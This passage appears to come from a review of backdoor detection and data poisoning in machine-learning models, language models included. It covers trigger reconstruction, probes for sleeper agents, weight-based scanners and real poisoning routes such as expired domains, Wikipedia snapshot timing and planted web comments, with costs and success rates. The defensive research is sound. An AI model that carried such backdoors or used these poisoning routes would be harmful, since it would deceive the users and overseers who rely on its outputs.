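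Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, based a test on this imprecision. The models were classifiers that detect prompt injections, inputs that try to override a system's instructions. Each combined a pretrained language model with an adapter, a small file of added weights produced by low-rank fine-tuning. The poisoned classifiers classified harmful inputs as harmless when the trigger, a citation of a technical document, came first.

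Lelle's test puts a range of short phrases in front of harmful inputs and records how often the phrases cause errors on average, and how far the most effective phrase stands out from the rest. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. When none did, it still caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. But with a different trigger made of common words, no other category of phrase in the test set off the backdoor, and one of the two measures failed completely.

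Testers can't count on such imprecision, because adversarial training can make a backdoor respond more narrowly, as *Sleeper Agents* showed.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A defender with access to the model can search for a trigger systematically. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, assumes that one label may be the attacker's target and looks for the smallest change that gives every image this label. It uses a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $p$, which supplies the new values. For each label $t$, it minimises

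$$\text{loss}\big(t,\ (1-m)\,x + m\,p\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The first term pushes the classifier towards $t$, and the second keeps the altered area small.

For the road-sign classifier with the sticker backdoor, the search might have to change about 100 pixels to get every sign classified as "yield" or "no entry", but only 12 for "speed limit". An unusually small mask suggests a backdoor, and the pattern under it roughly shows the trigger. The method works best on small, fixed patches, because a faint trigger spread over the whole image needs a large mask.

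The largest set of detection contests was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models, including image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models with known reference models, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction needed more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew in later rounds.

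The tasks and attacks also changed between rounds, so size alone may not explain why the weight analysis became less effective. Reese and colleagues note that a technique developed for one kind of model often fails on another and takes a lot of work to adapt.

Language models pose two further problems for trigger reconstruction. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. The defender also doesn't know which output to look for, since an attacker could choose anything from a political opinion to insecure code. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants used gradients to search for planted triggers in Pythia models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that their recall, which measures how much of the planted triggers the search recovered, was only about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at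 random.

### Microsoft's scanner

A January 2026 report by Reese and colleagues concludes that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft described a scanner that avoids much of the blind search by extracting poisoned training data from the model.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally introduce a chat and extracts suspicious pieces of text from the output. It then tests each piece for the effects of a trigger. The model's attention tends to concentrate on a trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, because the model gives the attacker's fixed response instead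 of one of many possible answers. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates and doesn't require retraining or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is much better than the contest result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models. A public collection of models probably contains very few poisoned ones, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false.

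Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. When the trigger made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. It also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

The scanner may be worse at detecting triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a certain tone and subject. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. However, they used a single sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner tries 510 by Khilar's count, so this tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner.

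### Linear probes

A defender can also try to detect when a backdoor activates, without knowing its trigger. A linear probe does this using one direction in the model's internal activity. To build one, researchers record the activity for two contrasting texts, such as a statement that the model is about to do something dangerous and a denial of it. The difference between the two recordings is the direction $d$. For a new prompt with activity $a$, the probe computes the score $a \cdot d$ and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

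Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on the backdoored models that Hubinger and others had built. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.99, even when the contrasting texts used to build them had nothing to do with the trigger. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

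This result may not extend to other backdoors. Hubinger's group trained its models intensively to switch between two kinds of behaviour, which may have produced an unusually clear internal signal. A few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining might leave a fainter signal. Attackers who control training could also try to hide the signal from a probe they know about. A probe reacts only when the trigger appears, so it can monitor a model in use but can't establish beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

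*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose backdoors switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But many of these didn't control the behaviour, and turning them off rarely kept the output in English. Turning off features in the residual stream, the running signal passed from layer to layer, worked better. A defender who finds a reliable sign of a backdoor therefore can't assume that removing it will disable the backdoor.

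### Reading the weights

Analysing the weights doesn't require running the model, which makes it attractive for websites that host hundreds of thousands of adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces each adapter to 20 numbers representing how it changes the attention layers. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly labelled every test adapter as clean or poisoned for three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the classifier needs labelled examples of clean and poisoned adapters (400 and 100 per model, according to Khilar), and an attacker may use a poisoning method that the examples don't include.

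Khilar needs no poisoned examples and tries to recover part of the trigger. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted version from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score high after any fine-tuning, so the raw ranking is almost useless. Khilar therefore also computes the scores for several clean fine-tuned models and ranks each token by how many standard deviations its score is above the clean average. For example, a token that scores 90 is only half a standard deviation above normal if clean models average 88 with a standard deviation of 4. It would rank below a token that scores 30 against a clean average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, which is ten standard deviations above normal.

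On models with about 360 million parameters, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it, because the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar reset all the weights that the method reads.

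### Backdoors that resemble natural features

Suppose 600 horse photographs in a training set carry the same photographer's watermark, and the network learns to label anything with that watermark "horse". An attacker could have added the same 600 photographs to create a backdoor. The data and the trained network would be identical in both cases, so no detector could tell them apart. Khaddaj and others argued in 2023 that backdoors can't in general be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Detection by spectral signatures, for example, depends on poison being the main source of variation within a class.

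The TrojAI teams encountered this problem in practice. Clean models often learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". Reporting one is a false positive if the detector is meant to identify sabotage, but the flaw in the model is real.

Planted backdoors can also use components that a model relies on for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned a language-switching backdoor in pretraining. It compared the ten attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two groups shared three to six heads (overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43). A defender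 who looks for a separate backdoor circuit might therefore miss much of the backdoor, and removing the shared heads could damage ordinary language ability.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in certain two-layer networks from any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. In one kind of network with randomly chosen weights, the trainer draws the weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, and they look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the secret. Khilar cites later extensions to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers, and to some deep networks for which even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the defender.

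All these results assume an attacker who sets the weights directly, like the dishonest contractor in the BadNets scenario. An attacker who only contributes data has to rely on the victim's training to create the backdoor. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that this limits how well the backdoor can hide. If training on poisoned examples produces a mechanism that recognises the trigger, that mechanism can be learned from examples, so a defender could in principle learn it too. A recognition rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't be planted by data poisoning. This is encouraging for defenders who suspect poisoned data, but learning the mechanism may take too much computation for a large model.

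### Does model size help the attacker or the defender?

Few detection tests vary a model's size or architecture while keeping the attack and the detector the same. The table includes some that only cover a range of sizes.

| Test | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, spectral signatures | ResNet and VGG | Similar detection on both |
| Lelle, phrases added to inputs | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | The threshold set on the smaller model also worked on the larger |
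| Lelle, weight statistic | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 |
| Lelle, weight statistic | Adapter rank 8, 16 and 32 | AUC of 1.00 at each rank, but with different thresholds |
| *LLM Forensics*, internal features | 1 and 8 billion parameters | Near-perfect separation of triggered prompts |
| Microsoft, trigger recovery | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Effective overall, with no separate results by size |

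Lelle's comparison of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models is the most direct. The larger model was easier to poison, with an attack success rate of 58% after five poisoned examples, against 0% for the smaller one. The weight statistic measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed different parts of the model. It separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly in the smaller model. In the larger model, the random starting point affected the statistic more than the poison did, and no related statistic had an AUC above 0.70.

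This suggests that backdoors can be harder to detect from the weights of a larger model, but the evidence is thin. The larger model's test included only four clean adapters, so its AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.14. Some of its 19 poisoned adapters were trained on as few as three poisoned examples and may hardly have learned the backdoor. The best statistic also differed between two small models from different families. The one that worked perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen had an AUC of only 0.56 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, where others scored 1.00. The lower AUC at 7 billion parameters may therefore be partly due to a poorly chosen statistic rather than the model's size.

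Comparing adapter ranks is a cleaner test of capacity. A higher rank lets fine-tuning make more complex changes to the same model. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%, so better performance on the main task can't explain the difference, though it might in the comparisons of ResNets and CLIP models. Extra capacity made the backdoor easier to plant but didn't hide it from the weight statistic, which still separated clean from poisoned adapters at every rank when the threshold was reset for that rank. The rank-16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

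Some detectors might work better on models with more capacity. Spectral signatures work better when the network has learned the backdoor strongly, and Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised its poison. Larger models may do both more readily, but none of the results above directly test whether these detectors improve with size. But weight analysis may miss poison in models with spare capacity, according to an observation by Huster and others that Khilar cites.

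Khilar also cites a theorem that links capacity to detection. Leaving out a constant factor, the defender's best chance of a correct verdict is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon\right),$$

where VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the model class and $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the model's answer.

Suppose a defender wants to know whether an input contains a trigger. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model and trains a new model on them, which takes roughly as many examples as the VC dimension. If none of those examples activates the backdoor, the new model learns only the normal behaviour, so it will disagree with the suspect model on an input that contains the trigger. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in 10,000, the sample has about a 10% chance of including an affected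 input, so the method works about 90% of the time. With a VC dimension of 10,000, the formula gives the defender no better than even odds.

The theorem assumes the attacker can choose any function in the class, so a data poisoner may be easier to catch than the theorem implies. The same work also includes a detection method for decision trees that uses the tree's structure, without running the tree on any input.

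## Web measurements, reported incidents and practitioner surveys

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker first has to get it past crawlers and filters that somebody else controls. Researchers can measure how easily this could be done without harming anyone, but it is much harder to find out whether anybody has already done it.

### Expired web addresses

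Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that most research on poisoning assumes the attacker can alter the training set, and they asked whether an outsider could. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the pictures. Users download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures under the old captions. They call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it see different content.

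The table shows how much of some of these datasets was hosted on expired domains, and the minimum share an attacker could have bought for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
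| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets have a larger percentage of their images exposed, but they are much smaller. For $1,000, an attacker would have bought control of about 600 images in FaceScrub and at least 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their percentage, the newer datasets are the better target.

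An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset only if people still download it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of pictures. Even with a strict definition of a download, they counted more than 800 in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, which makes this attack harder than the one on captioned images that Carlini and Terzis had tested. To test whether it still works, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains were for sale. A model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen image in 60% of cases, though this figure is rough because they used only ten target classes. Attacks meant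 to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched CC-3M for domains that hosted more than ten images and had changed both owner and pictures since the dataset's release. They found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed, and a check of a few thousand domains found nothing malicious. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing an attack, but it covers only two datasets and one method, up to August 2022.

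### Wikipedia snapshots

Language models usually learn from Wikipedia through periodic snapshots. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves the false text permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict the timing of snapshots well enough to exploit this, and estimated that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of these editions were easier to poison than the English one.

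The researchers based the estimate on past edit records and changed no pages themselves. They acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But an attacker may need far less than that. English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so 250 would be about 0.004% of them.

### What the dataset keepers changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned dataset maintainers, those of six datasets added cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does, so a downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. They notified Wikipedia and suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding them back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes, but they don't report that Wikipedia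 adopted either measure.

Hashes protect only the users who check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the download programs ignored them. Checking also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who required a match would lose about 60% of the images still available. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

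### Poison in web comments

Hashes don't help with ordinary web text, for which no trusted original exists. Much of it reaches developers through Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages. Besides their training runs on planted opinions, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 archived pages and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the saved copies with poisoned ones and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The poison survived text extraction on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

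$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

That is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}.$$

Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). But the attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%.

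The figure of 190,000 could be too high or too low. It includes pages with no comment section, and an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 attempts. It could be too low because it assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted posts without an account, and moderators and spam filters would remove some of the posts that were accepted. The researchers tested their posts only on local copies of WordPress, a common publishing program, with its default settings, and not on live websites.

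The 250-document threshold may also not apply to comments. Graf's poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. If the number of tokens matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, and more than 6 million attempts, to match that total. Nobody has tested whether 250 comments, each within an otherwise ordinary page, can plant a backdoor.

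Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than poisoned ones, so most pages failed because of their language or general quality rather than the poison. Rewording the poisoned comments over several rounds with a language model's help did not significantly help them pass. The test covered only the Dolma 3 pipeline, and companies that train commercial models may use quite different filters.

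Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that false claims about a company survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore almost eliminate the gibberish attack, for which 250 documents were enough.

Advertisements did not give attackers a way to insert text into the archived pages. None of the more than one million advertising slots in those pages contained advertisers' text, because a browser loads an advertisement only when somebody opens the page.

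### Spam filters and malware collections

Spam filters have the longest record of attempted poisoning, since they learn from messages that anyone can send. Stern, Mason and Shepherd showed in 2004 that putting common English words in spam could cause a filter to flag legitimate mail as spam, four years before the attack usually listed among the first poisoning attacks. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed this and other tests of filters based on word statistics. Some of the attacks only disguised a message, which is evasion, but others changed what the filter learned.

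He also tried a poisoning attack of his own on a filter that automatically retrained itself on every message it sorted. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained a single invented word, to dilute the statistics for real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". He also noticed that companies' opinions tended to match their products. Two firms that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while a seller of statistical filters said it had little effect.

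Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that they made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. Mason (2008) replied in a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, *interesting paper*, that the attack was very similar to one from 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers using such attacks.

Ten years later there was better evidence of real attempts. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These were attempts at data poisoning in the strict sense, because the spammers meant their false reports to become false labels. Bursztein had direct knowledge of Google's defences,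 which makes this one of the best-documented cases. But he doesn't report that any of the attempts succeeded, and they were large enough to notice.

Evidence from malware collections is weaker. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces an attack catalogue compiled by the research organisation MITRE, investigators at the security company McAfee noticed a surge of unusual ransomware samples on a virus-sharing platform in 2020. Somebody had used a program to produce many variants of one file. Some couldn't run, but the platform still classified them as the same ransomware. Severi and colleagues assumed a similar route in their experiments on malware detectors. The files are documented, but the intention to poison a detector is an inference, and the account doesn't mention any detector that went wrong as a result.

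### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) but, as PCWorld noted at the time, didn't explain how the attack worked.

Whether Tay counts as data poisoning depends on whether it learned the offensive messages from users or only repeated them. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it post whatever a user typed. If that function produced the messages, users were misusing an ordinary feature and the model learned nothing. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced most of the worst examples to this function, but also found a milder one that didn't fit. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. According to MITRE's catalogue, in the version on PromptRiskDB,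 Tay later produced them unprompted for innocent users, which would be poisoning. Outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse was learned without Microsoft's records, so Tay is weak evidence about data poisoning.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites figures from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, showing that the sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, and the research group suspects that their real audience is AI systems. It calls this "LLM grooming", though its researchers describe the purpose only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

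In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, tested on 15 false stories from the network, had repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, according to The Decoder. A chatbot can repeat a false claim because the claim was in its training data or because it found an article by searching the web while writing its answer. The second case isn't data poisoning, because the model's parameters haven't changed, and the chatbot's developer can stop it by blocking the website. Many people concluded from the report that the propaganda had entered the training data, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states this as a fact. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) shows how easily people confuse the two, since its headline refers to training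 data but its quotation from NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much less repetition of false claims than NewsGuard's 33%. In April 2025, the study put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites, mostly while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The choice of questions probably also contributed to the difference, and 13 questions are too few to establish a general rate.

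The authors argue that the chatbots found Pravda pages because no reliable source had covered the same narrow subjects, a situation they call a data void. If grooming had worked, they would have expected links on a wide range of subjects. That expectation is doubtful, because poisoned training data would also have the most effect on subjects with little competing text, as with false claims about a rarely mentioned medicine. The links themselves are better evidence against grooming, because a chatbot that gives a working link to a recent article has most likely just found it by searching.

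The dates also suggest that the chatbots got the claims from search rather than training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but about 40,000 by November 2025. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 can't have learned much from 37 articles, although AI companies also run their own crawlers and the same claims circulated on other sites.

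Models built since then may have been trained on far more. A single Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion items, so 40,000 items would be 0.002% of it, but they could make up a large share of the text on an obscure subject. DFRLab couldn't test this because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared.

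It did test older propaganda. When given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the page at least 17 times. This is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, but not that the model would present its claims as true when asked. The test failed with articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Common Crawl never captured the articles of a Chinese network, Glassbridge, because the network's pages load their text the way most sites load advertisements.

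DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. This is fair for the RT article if "compromised" means that the article is present in the data. DFRLab also claims that only complete retraining can remove harmful content. That is too strong, because instruction tuning removed most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

### Artists' use of Nightshade

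Some people poison data to protect their own work. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes faint changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on many of them learns false associations and, for example, draws a cat when asked for a dog. The researchers demonstrated this effect in experiments, and many artists have downloaded the tool. The downloads show that people want to poison image generators, but they don't show how many altered pictures developers collected, how many survived resizing and filtering, or whether any commercial generator got worse.

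### Backdoors in deployed language models

As of October 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public report of outsiders planting a backdoor in a deployed language model through its training data, though a company may have disclosed such a case without much press coverage. *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade article from ExecutiveGov, explains the threat to military systems using laboratory experiments and the Pravda network as its examples.

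In July 2026, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* described how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a freely downloadable model to write insecure code. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise, as in most of the fine-tuning experiments on model size. She controlled the training, but an attacker could do the same and publish the poisoned version of a popular model for others to download. This attack would not depend on the uncertain process of getting poisoned comments past crawlers and filters into training data.

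### Surveys of practitioners

Companies may know about attacks that never reach the news. In 2020, Kumar and others interviewed 28 organisations about the security of their machine-learning systems. More of them named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most, and most lacked the tools to deal with such attacks. Grosse and others later surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced and those that worried them. In another survey of 271 practitioners, they found that research often assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice, which agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues' criticism of federated-learning studies.

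Surveys of this size are better at measuring concern than at finding rare events. If 1% of organisations had suffered a poisoning attack and knew about it, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about 75% of the time, and a sample of 139 about 25% of the time. Respondents are also volunteers, so the samples aren't random. People who already worry about security are probably more likely to take part, and those who have had an embarrassing incident may be less willing to describe it.

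### Why silence is weak evidence

Respondents can also report only the attacks they have noticed. Victims of a successful backdoor may never learn of it, and a company that does find one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. If attackers have backdoored ten deployed models, and each backdoor independently has a 5% chance of becoming public, the probability that none has become public is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Someone who initially gave a 50% probability to ten such attacks and 50% to none should still give the ten attacks a probability of about 37% after hearing of no cases.

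The lack of reports is more informative about attacks on overall accuracy than about backdoors, because users would notice if a popular chatbot or spam filter suddenly got much worse. Backdoor attacks may be unreported because attackers succeeded without being caught, or because filters and post-training removed their poison. Attackers may also have preferred easier methods, such as placing false articles where a chatbot's search will find them.
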